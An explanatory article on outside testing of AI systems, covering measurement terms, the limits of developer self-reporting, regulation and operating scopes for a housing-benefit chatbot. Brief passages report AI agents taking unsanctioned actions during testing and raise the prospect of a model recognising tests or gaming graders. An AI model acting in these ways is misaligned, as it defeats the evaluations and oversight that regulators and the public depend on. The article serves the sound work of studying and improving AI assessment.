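# Independent measurement of AI systems: operating scopes, outside monitoring and evidence for regulators

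## What measuring an AI system from outside involves

Independent measurement of an AI system means that a body with no stake in the product tests it under written conditions and reports the results and how far off they could be. A number of researchers and policy groups want regulators and large buyers to base their decisions about AI on such measurements. Much of what outsiders know today comes from self-description, meaning what a developer publishes or files about its own system, such as a system card (the report that accompanies a new model), a safety framework or its own test scores. Proponents of independent measurement want an outside body, the assessor, to do the testing because developers have an interest in good results and cannot foresee every use of their products.

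### The model and the system around it

The word "AI" covers both a model and a product built on one, and an assessor has to know which of the two they are measuring. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent distinction between the terms. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (numbers set during training) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them), and that a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that takes requests and returns answers.

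A person who types a question into a bank's help window is using a system made up of a model, the instructions the bank wrote for it, the documents and tools it can reach (such as an account lookup), and filters that hold back certain answers. The customers matter too, since what the product does depends on who asks and how.

The distinction between a model and the application built on it can determine who is to blame for harmful output. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the material.

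Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (the prompt, memory, search, tools and screen design around the model) and C is the context (who uses it, for which task, under whose oversight). They imagine two clinics that run an identical model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before answering. The same weights produce different behaviour in the two clinics, so testing the weights alone could not reveal the difference. Testing M reveals B only if S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

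That follows almost from logic alone, but it doesn't establish how much the surroundings matter in practice. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six leading models through four safety benchmarks, which are standard question sets with a scoring rule. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and then inside three different software wrappers, producing 60,112 scored answers. One wrapper, which splits a task among separate copies of the model and merges their replies, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The other two each changed the average by 0.8 points.

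Averaged across the six models, scores seem to hold up fairly well across wrappers, and the choice of wrapper explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But approval decisions concern individual models, and the same wrapper can affect them in opposite ways. On the same sycophancy questions, the task-splitting wrapper made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Part of the overall drop occurred because the splitting step usually lost the multiple-choice options, so the copies were unintentionally given an open question. An assessor who tested only the bare model would have missed both this fault and the differences between models.

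An assessor cannot assume that a wrapper tested on one model will work the same way on another. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same wrapper, a prompt that told them to help users check their answers. In blind scoring of 180 transcripts across four set-ups, the prompt raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's.

A system's clean record also doesn't show that the model behind it would behave well in someone else's product, because a strict filter can block the model's bad outputs. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in its training set, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the disclosures changed the service, but the data may have stayed in the model.

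### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification and monitoring

People in the field use these words loosely and often interchangeably, as Bogen found in *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. New York City, for instance, requires a "bias audit" of software that employers use to screen job candidates. The main part of this audit is calculating selection rates by sex and ethnicity, which is an evaluation under stricter definitions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, has the most usable definitions of the first three terms.

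*Evaluation* is any activity that measures or characterises the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, evaluate models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing revealed safety issues that developers then addressed.

*Verification* is narrower and checks only whether a specific claim is true. For example, if a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, a verifier checks that figure against the records without judging how good the model is.

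In an *audit*, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. If a developer's safety policy requires a named committee to approve each release, for example, an auditor would ask for the committee's minutes, compare their dates with the release dates and interview the members. An audit may well include evaluations, but "auditor" is best kept for the person who checks claims and records against criteria.

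In *certification*, a certifier examines something against stated requirements and, if it meets them, issues a certificate that strangers can rely on. Trade inspectors do this for shop scales. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. That certificate covers the company's management system and doesn't include an error rate for any chatbot. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for another kind of certificate, based on outcomes, so that buyers and investors could tell organisations that can substantiate their claims from those that only make them.

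*Monitoring* is measurement that continues after a system is deployed. An assessor might send a chatbot the same 200 questions every night and raise an alarm when the answers change. Brundage and colleagues want automated checks like this for anything that changes quickly, because an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### The parts of a measurement

Testing a chatbot involves the same elements as weighing apples at a greengrocer's. The *measurand* is the exact quantity to be measured, here the mass of the apples without the bag. The *instrument* is the scale. The *reference* is a set of weights of known mass, and *calibration* is comparing the scale with them to find how far it reads high or low. The *conditions* are a level counter and a scale that reads zero when the pan is empty. The *result* is 1.02 kilograms, and the *uncertainty* is how far the true mass might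 be from that result, perhaps ten grams either way.

Whoever checked the weights used a better reference, which had itself been checked against a better one, and so on up to the national standard. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) calls this property traceability in its international vocabulary of measurement. A measurement is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. The vocabulary also shows why the definition of the measurand, the quantity to be measured, should include conditions. If the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, the measurer has to correct for the rod's different length at room temperature.

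An invented chatbot tells a railway's passengers whether they can have a refund. The measurand must be more specific than "accuracy". It could be the share of refund conversations in which the June version misstates what the passenger is owed, when members of the public write to it in English. The instrument is everything used to produce the number: the test questions, the software that sends them, and the human or machine grader that marks the replies. For a reference, the assessor can have refund specialists mark a batch of replies and agree on the verdicts, then check how often the grader departs from them. The conditions include the chatbot's instructions, the fare rules it can look up, and whether test passengers send one message or five. If the grader finds 12 wrong answers in 400 conversations, the result is 3%, with a range of roughly 2% to 5% from chance in the choice of conversations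 alone.

The share of wrong answers can be measured because JCGM allows counting. Wrongness itself does not seem measurable, since JCGM excludes properties without a magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. A harder problem is what the vocabulary calls definitional uncertainty. Any definition has a finite amount of detail, so a range of values will fit it even if the instrument is perfect. For apples, the range is too small to matter. For refund advice, two sensible specialists may disagree about whether a correct but incomplete answer misstates what the passenger is owed, and more test conversations will not settle the disagreement.

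Chatbot tests are also far less settled as instruments than a scale. Gringras put the same benchmark questions to models in multiple-choice and open form, and measured safety moved by about 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks, not always in the same direction. The two forms need different scoring methods, so the gap comes from the measuring procedure and isn't evidence that the models became safer or less safe. Changing the scoring alone, by replacing the model that judged the answers with a simple search for words of refusal, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

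*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the nature of what is being measured. Length is a single attribute with agreed rules for measuring it, while AI testers try to measure capability, fairness, robustness and other attributes that overlap and lack firm definitions. The systems also change between tests, and their behaviour shifts with context. Testers mostly have to infer these attributes from indirect signs, as psychologists infer intelligence from test items. This raises the question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The refund chatbot is an easier case than a test of "honesty" because the fare rules are written down.

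Stated confidence needs calibration as much as scales do. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) gives the example of two organisations that each report 95% confidence that their system is operating safely. If the first organisation's statements at that level turn out right about 95 times in 100 and the second's much less often, the same figure means different things, and a reader cannot tell from it which organisation's confidence is well calibrated.

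### Where the method comes from

Most of this vocabulary comes from metrology, the science of measurement. Its common framework for expressing uncertainty is the GUM, which seven international organisations prepared in 1993; the current introduction is JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023). Older practice aimed at a single true value and treated the rest as error. Under the newer approach, the measurer reports a range of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity being measured, in a form the recipient can use to make a decision. According to *No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* (2026), laboratories in different countries could use the same units before the GUM and still mean different things by their figures. The GUM solved this problem only because national institutes, calibration laboratories, international comparisons and accreditation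 schemes supported its use, and AI testing has little of that support yet. The same paper warns against applying the GUM to AI unchanged, since whether an AI's output is acceptable also depends on law and ethics.

One attempt to apply metrology to AI began in summer 2024, when the non-profit Humane Intelligence launched an AI Metrology Working Group under Rumman Chowdhury. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), the group grew into an initiative called FRAME, which draws as much on the evaluation of social programmes as on laboratory physics. Its purpose is to find out what works, for whom and in what circumstances.

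The second ancestor is the commissioning of industrial plant. Before the buyer of a chemical works signs for it, engineers check the installed pipes and instruments against the drawings, run water through the plant, then bring in the real feedstock and measure output against the contract. They do this even if every pump arrived with a test certificate. *Commissioning* an AI system likewise means testing it and signing it off for a stated use before it enters service. Testing the assembled system on site addresses the gap between model and system.

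The idea of having an outsider examine AI systems comes partly from financial audit. A company writes its own accounts, and an independent accountant examines the books and gives an opinion on them. Britain required companies to appoint auditors in 1844, and the United States set up a board to inspect auditors in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also say the comparison is weak because an auditor needs meaningful standards to audit against. Accountants have had such standards for decades, but AI developers still write many of their own.

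### Who takes part, and in what order

The *developer* trains the model or substantially extends it. The *deployer* puts a system into use and is often a different organisation, like the invented railway, that has never seen the model's weights. The *assessor* tests, audits or monitors. International standards call a body that checks things against requirements a conformity assessment body. The definition that IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) repeats from ISO/IEC 17000 excludes accreditation, which is the separate job of checking those bodies. The *regulator* sets requirements and can act when a system fails them. *Affected people* include the passenger who is wrongly told that no refund is due, and they seldom choose the system or see its test results. Whether a scheme works can still depend on their cooperation. *No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* attributes the poor uptake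 of Japan's Covid contact-tracing app partly to citizens having no way to check how the authorities would use their data.

The work runs in this order:

1. The deployer, with the developer's help, writes the *operating scope*: the version, uses, users, conditions and permitted actions for which it seeks approval.
2. Whoever commissions the work, a deployer or a regulator, chooses an assessor and checks its independence and skill.
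3. The parties agree what the assessor may see, do and publish.
4. The assessor builds tests that fit the scope and calibrates the graders.
5. The assessor reports results with their uncertainty, and a *decision rule* turns them into pass or fail. Bogen advises fixing the acceptable range before the test.
6. Once the system is in service, the assessor watches for *drift*, a change in the system, its users or its surroundings that makes the earlier results unreliable.
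7. Everyone involved keeps an *evidence trail*, the linked records from which a third party can reconstruct what the assessor measured, on which version and with what result.
8. The deployer or the regulator acts: it approves, restricts, repairs or withdraws the system.

Record-keeping starts with the first step, wherever it appears in the list, because the parties can't reconstruct an operating scope later if nobody wrote it down. They repeat the sequence when the developer swaps in a new model or the railway opens its chatbot to a new group of passengers, going back to the operating scope and working out which of the old results still hold.

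## Why developers' own accounts are not enough

When a developer reports that its chatbot is safe and a consumer group disagrees, a regulator has to decide who is right. The developer knows far more about the system than the regulator does. It also chose which tests to run and which results to publish, and it earns more if the results are good. A regulator who has only the developer's report cannot tell whether a good score reflects a good product or a flattering choice of tests.

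A developer can publish a misleading figure without lying. Suppose the invented railway's chatbot gets refunds wrong in 3% of conversations. Its developer tests it five times, each time on 400 fresh conversations, and publishes only the lowest error rate. Each result will typically differ from 3% by nearly a percentage point through chance alone, so the published figure will be about 2% on average. It comes from a real test, but readers would need the other four results to see that it is too low.

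The strength of the argument against relying on developers' own accounts depends on how much more developers know than outsiders, how selectively they publish and how much they profit from good results.

### What developers know

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about their main models. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and who uses the models after release and to what effect. Outsiders are unlikely to work these out from the product alone.

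Companies tended to publish test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well from memory.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

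A company that trains a general-purpose model also often lacks knowledge of the settings in which other people will use it, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. The railway knows its own fare rules and passengers better than any model developer does. So the developer knows far more than others about how the model was made, but has a much smaller advantage in knowing how well it does a particular job.

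### What they choose to publish

The same study has the best evidence on what developers leave out. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. They scored each document on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of the people who label data. A document scored 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave results but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered labelling and moderation work at all.

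Part of that gap comes from how the researchers collected evaluations. They searched for outside evaluations of each subject, so outsiders who had tested nothing were not in the sample. Developers' release reports were included regardless and scored zero for any subject they omitted. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting was, not how good the tests were. These limitations do less to explain the decline over time. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release, and the researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

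Narrower studies have found gaps on more urgent subjects. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), on sexual abuse images of children, reports a check of the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Among those with a model or system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and several others had no public card. The paper cautions that their developers may still have strong safeguards, but a regulator could not learn that from the documents.

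When developers do write about safety, they are often vague. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety sections that give warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested for it or which failures they saw. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards cover the model but leave out access controls, logging and other parts of the deployed system. Developers' commitments are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored leading companies' plans for managing severe risks, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

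Information missing from one document may be disclosed in another. *ES-Trace* (2026) compared the model cards of 26 code-writing models with technical papers and other documents about the same models. The cards had no evidence on 55% of the ethical-sourcing items, and the figure was still 34% after the other documents were added. Studies based only on model cards therefore overstate how much developers leave undisclosed.

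More detailed cards would help, but they wouldn't settle a dispute either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present test results, warns that developers may pass off complete paperwork as evidence of a good evaluation. The railway's developer could fill in the whole card for its best test run and still leave out the other four runs.

### What they gain from good results

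Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulation. Another said companies consider the environment a touchy subject and, to avoid looking bad, "just don't report anything". Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common this is, but they fit the decline in environmental reporting after 2023.

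Commercial pressure can also favour openness. IBM scored 95 in the transparency index, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored well above those that sell to consumers, possibly because business customers ask harder questions. Popularity doesn't seem to have the same effect, at least among models that anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found no meaningful link between how widely people use a model and how deeply its developer documents it.

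Developers sometimes publish unfavourable results too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute each described AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. A regulator can reasonably give such admissions more weight than good scores, since the company had less to gain by making them, but the company still decides which admissions to make.

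### What testing found that the documents missed

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, directly compared documents with testing. They studied software that reads emotions from faces, a use that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. The software came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's mood, as read from their face through a webcam. The original software was no longer being developed, so the researchers rebuilt it and assessed their version with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue relies mainly on documentation.

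The model had to choose among anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right about 54% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected from random guessing. In further tests, the researchers found that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, even when it was right. Spreading confidence evenly across four choices would put 25% on each. They also measured entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its confidence. The result was 1.38, and the maximum for four choices is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The accuracy figures had not shown that the model's confidence was spread almost evenly.

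The researchers concluded that the model was not dependable, which may be a little harsh. The model was right 54% of the time with 27% confidence, so its confidence understated its accuracy. Its training rewarded it for favouring the right emotion regardless of the size of its scores, which might explain some of their flatness. But a user who wanted to discard doubtful answers had no way to identify them, and could not have learned this from the documents.

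The team then built a larger model and trained it on more varied data. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, and the new version met their reliability and fairness criteria. An outsider might have questioned the reliability verdict because, if the two figures come from the same images, the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 11 points. They might also have questioned the fairness verdict, because the model was right for only 46% of faces aged 70 or over. The researchers accepted this because they could find no more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience.

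Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that they were testing their own system. Their study is good evidence that testing finds faults that documents miss, but it isn't evidence that outsiders find more than insiders, because insiders found this fault. An outsider could have added a second opinion on the pass marks.

### Who the law asks to do the testing

Most of the rules governments have written so far leave testing to the organisation that has a stake in the result. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in twenty "middle powers", meaning places that host no developer of the most advanced models but still have some influence over how people use them. The sample includes the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, and excludes the United States and China. They worked from the original legal and policy texts up to 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision separately.

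The paper identifies 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions it covers. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty for assessment by an independent third party. These groups overlap because a few instruments offer a choice. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and the rest are in guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed. Two of the six apply to the organisation that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act of 2025, although the paper's abstract counts only the European duty. Even the EU does not require an outside assessor.

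Regulators may not see developers' self-assessments. Of the provisions in the survey that require developers to assess large-scale risks, fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Most of the provisions that call for safety testing set no threshold or failure condition, so a company could test its model and file the result without any standard for whether it had passed.

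These counts should be read with care because the study is a working paper, gives a line in a draft bill the same weight as an article in force, and leaves out the two countries where most of the leading developers are. The counts also do not measure whether any self-assessment was wrong. But they make it hard to argue that regulators already have independent evidence and merely fail to use it.

### The case for leaving it to insiders

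The obvious objection to outside measurement is that developers know their systems best. The industry's fullest statement of this objection is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Forum says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Outsiders might confirm a developer's tests, try different methods, or bring expertise the company lacks, for example in biological weapons. But few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare.

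An outside assessor who doesn't know how to get a model to perform at its best may miss a dangerous ability that the developer's own staff would have found. Reuel and colleagues write that only developers can report with authority on where the training data came from, who labelled it and what it all cost, so outside assessors still need the developer's records.

Developers who know a system well can still make mistakes in testing it. The Frontier Model Forum itself reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in the test software, scores that shift with small changes in wording, and biased marking. It also lists faults that reviewers find in developers' safety arguments, such as selecting data that support their case and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

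The Forum also describes developers as deciding when to call in an assessor and how deep the work should go, and it wants assessors to receive only the information they need. This arrangement is sensible for hiring a consultant but poor for settling a dispute, because the developer again chooses what gets tested. The Forum takes no position on whether the law should require outside assessment. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have since committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations, but as its title suggests, access doesn't guarantee a useful result.

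A cheaper option, which the Forum mentions in passing, is to use internal assessors who are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. They could catch coding errors and weak reasoning as well as most outsiders could, but they would be of little use to a regulator who doubts the company as a whole.

### Are the methods ready?

Another worry is that the tests aren't good enough to base any law on. The UK AI Security Institute, which coordinates an international network of government testing bodies, reports a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but says there is no settled practice for doing so. Familiar scores can also mislead. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model does.

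Supporters of measurement largely agree that better tools are needed. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, describe an urgent need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI. Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, opened a call for evidence in September 2026 to help its new Centre for AI Measurement decide which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

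Methods for testing AI systems are immature, so a law that fixed today's tests could well lock in bad ones. Developers' own accounts have the same weakness, because developers use these methods to test their own products. This is much less of a problem when testing a system's answers about refunds than when testing how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

Legislators could start by requiring developers to disclose their test methods and let outsiders repeat the tests, and set pass marks only once the tests are good enough to justify them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a submission to the US standards agency, supports work on international testing standards for advanced general-purpose AI. The risk of postponing obligations is that legislators never impose them. Schwab and colleagues found that governments were building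 testing capacity first and putting off obligations. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that the measurements used to judge AI belong to the same industry as the products and face the same competitive pressures. They build on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they will be judged, they work on the measure instead of the thing it stands for. Schools teach to the test, for example, and programmers judged by lines of code write long programs.

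Gasser and colleagues think teaching to the test is a worse problem in AI than in schools, because a developer can feed benchmark results straight into training, whereas a teacher has to study the exam and change the lessons. Developers can also train on a test by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened with GPT-4, whose training data included several standard benchmarks. Making a test official doesn't remove the danger. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over, and Gasser and colleagues warn that an AI model could learn to do something similar without being told to.

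Their diagnosis seems hostile to outside measurement, but their remedies would require more outside assessors. They want several measures instead of one overall score, and they want overseers to watch for signs that a test has stopped working, such as leading models bunching near the top or scores rising while real-world outcomes don't improve. In practice, this means periodic independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses that make a benchmark lapse unless someone revalidates it. Their closing example is the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror was the wrong shape by about two microns. The instruments used to check it before launch were badly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent cross-check.

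Not every measure seems bound to decay. A benchmark decays because its fixed set of questions is a proxy for something else. If an assessor keeps sampling new refund conversations and has specialists check them against the fare rules, the developer's easiest way to improve its score may be to get more refunds right. The measure could still fail if the chatbot learned to recognise test passengers or to write wrong answers that convinced the specialists, but the developer would have to work harder to raise its score that way.

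The objection doesn't weaken the case against relying on self-description. It probably strengthens it, since a developer that trains on a benchmark is the last party that should vouch for the score. But it does undermine the idea that an outside body's approval is enough. If an independent laboratory runs the same public benchmark that the developer trained on, it will get the same inflated score and make it seem more credible. A laboratory that depends on developers' fees also has a reason not to look too closely. A regulator therefore has to ask where the test questions came from and when the result should expire, and compare the score with what happens in actual use, where monitoring is still weak.

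Gasser and colleagues also want affected communities to help decide what counts as harm. For the railway, that would mean asking passengers whether a correct answer they can't understand should count as wrong, a question an assessor can't answer by testing the chatbot.

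## Defining the operating scope

Suppose a national benefits agency wants to put a chatbot on its website to advise tenants about housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The agency expects 200,000 conversations a month and has set a limit of 1% for materially wrong advice. It asks an outside assessor whether the chatbot meets that limit.

The assessor can't answer until the agency specifies which conversations to include. Tenants may write in several languages, or ask about an eviction notice or a benefit whose rules are new to the assistant. The operating scope defines in advance which of these cases are included, and the approval covers nothing outside it.

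"Helps tenants with housing questions" would be a poor scope because an eviction notice is arguably a housing question. An easy check of the wording is to have two people who didn't write it mark the same 100 transcripts as inside or outside the scope. If they disagree about 15 of them, a 1% limit means little because nobody can say which conversations it applies to.

### Scopes in other industries

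Makers of automated vehicles already define operating scopes. SAE International, which defines the standard levels of driving automation, calls the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work its *operational design domain*. These can include places, road types, speeds, weather and time of day. A robotaxi company might limit its cars to mapped streets in one city, at up to 45 miles an hour, and not run them when it snows.

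A highly automated car also has to reach a safe stop by itself if conditions move outside its domain. A chatbot's scope needs an equivalent, such as handing the conversation to a person. Detecting when to do this is harder for a chatbot, because a car has sensors for rain and a map of where it may go, while a chatbot relies mainly on what people type. A tenant may not mention an eviction notice until the tenth message.

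US regulators of medical devices start from the *intended use*, which is the device's general purpose, and the *indications for use*, which are the condition and patients it is meant for. A program cleared to look for strokes on adults' brain scans isn't cleared for children's scans, however well it might do on them.

Medical regulators also have a way to approve software that will keep changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can make the updates the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA wants the plan to describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing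 them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The maker of the stroke program could, for instance, commit to retraining it every quarter on scans from new hospitals and releasing each new version only if it still finds a stated share of strokes in a fixed set of scans.

The EU's AI Act uses the term *intended purpose*. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes the Act's definition, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies. Sales material counts toward the intended purpose, as does the manual. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding a use in its terms of service while promoting that use elsewhere. The benefits agency should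 take the same care. An invitation in the chat window to "ask me anything about housing" would contradict the scope, and tenants would see only the invitation.

The intended purpose can also decide which legal duties apply. The AI Act puts systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits in its high-risk class. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application. The Commission considers it high-risk because its answers influence the decision. A system that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services and pre-fill their applications falls outside the class because it doesn't evaluate eligibility.

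The Commission gives no example of a chatbot that advises benefit claimants directly. Its closest example may be a tool that helps people complete a credit application and tells them how their answers could affect their chances. The Commission places that tool outside the high-risk class for credit scoring. If the same reasoning holds for benefits, the assistant could be outside the high-risk class when it explains rules to tenants but enter it once a case handler uses it to decide a claim. An agency in the EU would therefore have a strong reason to exclude casework from the scope and block staff from using the assistant for it. The guidelines are still a draft and aren't binding. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

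### Approving a use instead of a model

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that approval should attach to a particular use, because a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. On that view, an agency that buys an already approved model would still need to define its operating scope. The paper cites a field experiment in which management consultants did many tasks faster and better with AI, but on one complex task were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. Similarly, an assistant that explains the income rules well might still get the sum wrong for a household with a lodger.

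The fallacy in the title of Konrad and colleagues' paper is the belief that nobody should deploy a model in a sensitive field until its developers can explain its inner workings. They accept that such explanations are useful evidence but don't think they should determine whether a model is deployed. In one clinical study they cite, researchers found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well they could detect hazards in a model's internal signals and how well the model's answers reflected those hazards. Konrad and colleagues also point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw permission.

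People who do one task well tend to do related tasks well, so an examiner who watches a surgeon do a few operations learns something about how the surgeon would do others. If AI skills are as uneven as Konrad and colleagues believe, a few tests reveal much less about neighbouring tasks, and an AI system needs a narrower approval than a surgeon does. This difference weakens Konrad and colleagues' comparison with surgeons but supports their overall case.

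They propose a standard called *Verification Coverage*, which has six components. The right-hand column shows what each might require of the benefits agency.

| Component | What it asks | For the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | What share of real use falls inside the approved domain? | A monthly count of conversations inside and outside the scope |
| Verifier Strength | Can someone check the outputs, and will the checks still work on more capable models? | Specialists who compare answers with the benefit rules |
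| Monitoring Maturity | Would anyone notice failures and drift after release? | A sampling plan for live conversations |
| Accountability Clarity | Is a named party responsible? | A named senior official |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A way to challenge advice, with a record of response times |
| Revocation Readiness | Are there agreed triggers for restricting or withdrawing the system? | Written limits and someone with the power to act on them |

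Each component scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if not. For a deployment *d*, the overall result is VC_min(*d*) = min *v_i*(*d*), the lowest of the six scores. An agency with everything except an appeal route would average 0.83, but its result would be 0 and it would not get approval. The standard takes the lowest score because good monitoring doesn't help a tenant who has had wrong advice and can't challenge it. A result of 1 only allows a regulator or other authority to consider approval. It doesn't mean that the advice is accurate, so Konrad and colleagues want the standard reported beside performance scores.

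The weakest-part rule is strict. Konrad and colleagues rated the existing rules in five fields as high, medium or low on each component, and every field had at least one low. Medicine and credit were low on monitoring, employment was low on revocation, autonomous systems were low on contestability, and criminal justice was low on four of the six components. In medicine, a review they cite found that the documents for only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices included plans for a prospective study after release. If a low rating counts as 0, the rule would block any deployment in these fields that did only what existing rules require. Konrad and colleagues may intend this, since a deployer can add what the rules leave out.

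The paper doesn't explain how a medium rating becomes a 0 or a 1, though. It also gives no cut-off for Domain Coverage, which is a share that the scoring reduces to yes or no. A system with 96% of its use inside the approved domain could score the same as one with 60%. Whoever writes the scope has to choose the cut-off.

### The benefits assistant's scope

The agency's scope could look like this:

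| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 1.0: one dated version of the supplier's model, the agency's instructions, the answer filter and the index of benefit rules |
| Users | Adults who rent their home, or a friend or relative asking for them; no casework by agency staff |
| Uses | Explaining who can claim, how the agency works out the amount, which documents to send and when to report a change |
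| Languages and conditions | English and Spanish; typed conversations of up to 30 messages on the agency's website |
| Tools and permitted actions | May search the rule index, run the benefit calculator on figures the user types, and book a call with an adviser; may not open a claimant's file or submit or change a claim |
| Exclusions | Appeals, eviction notices, immigration status, other benefits and requests for a decision on a claim; the assistant must decline and offer an adviser |
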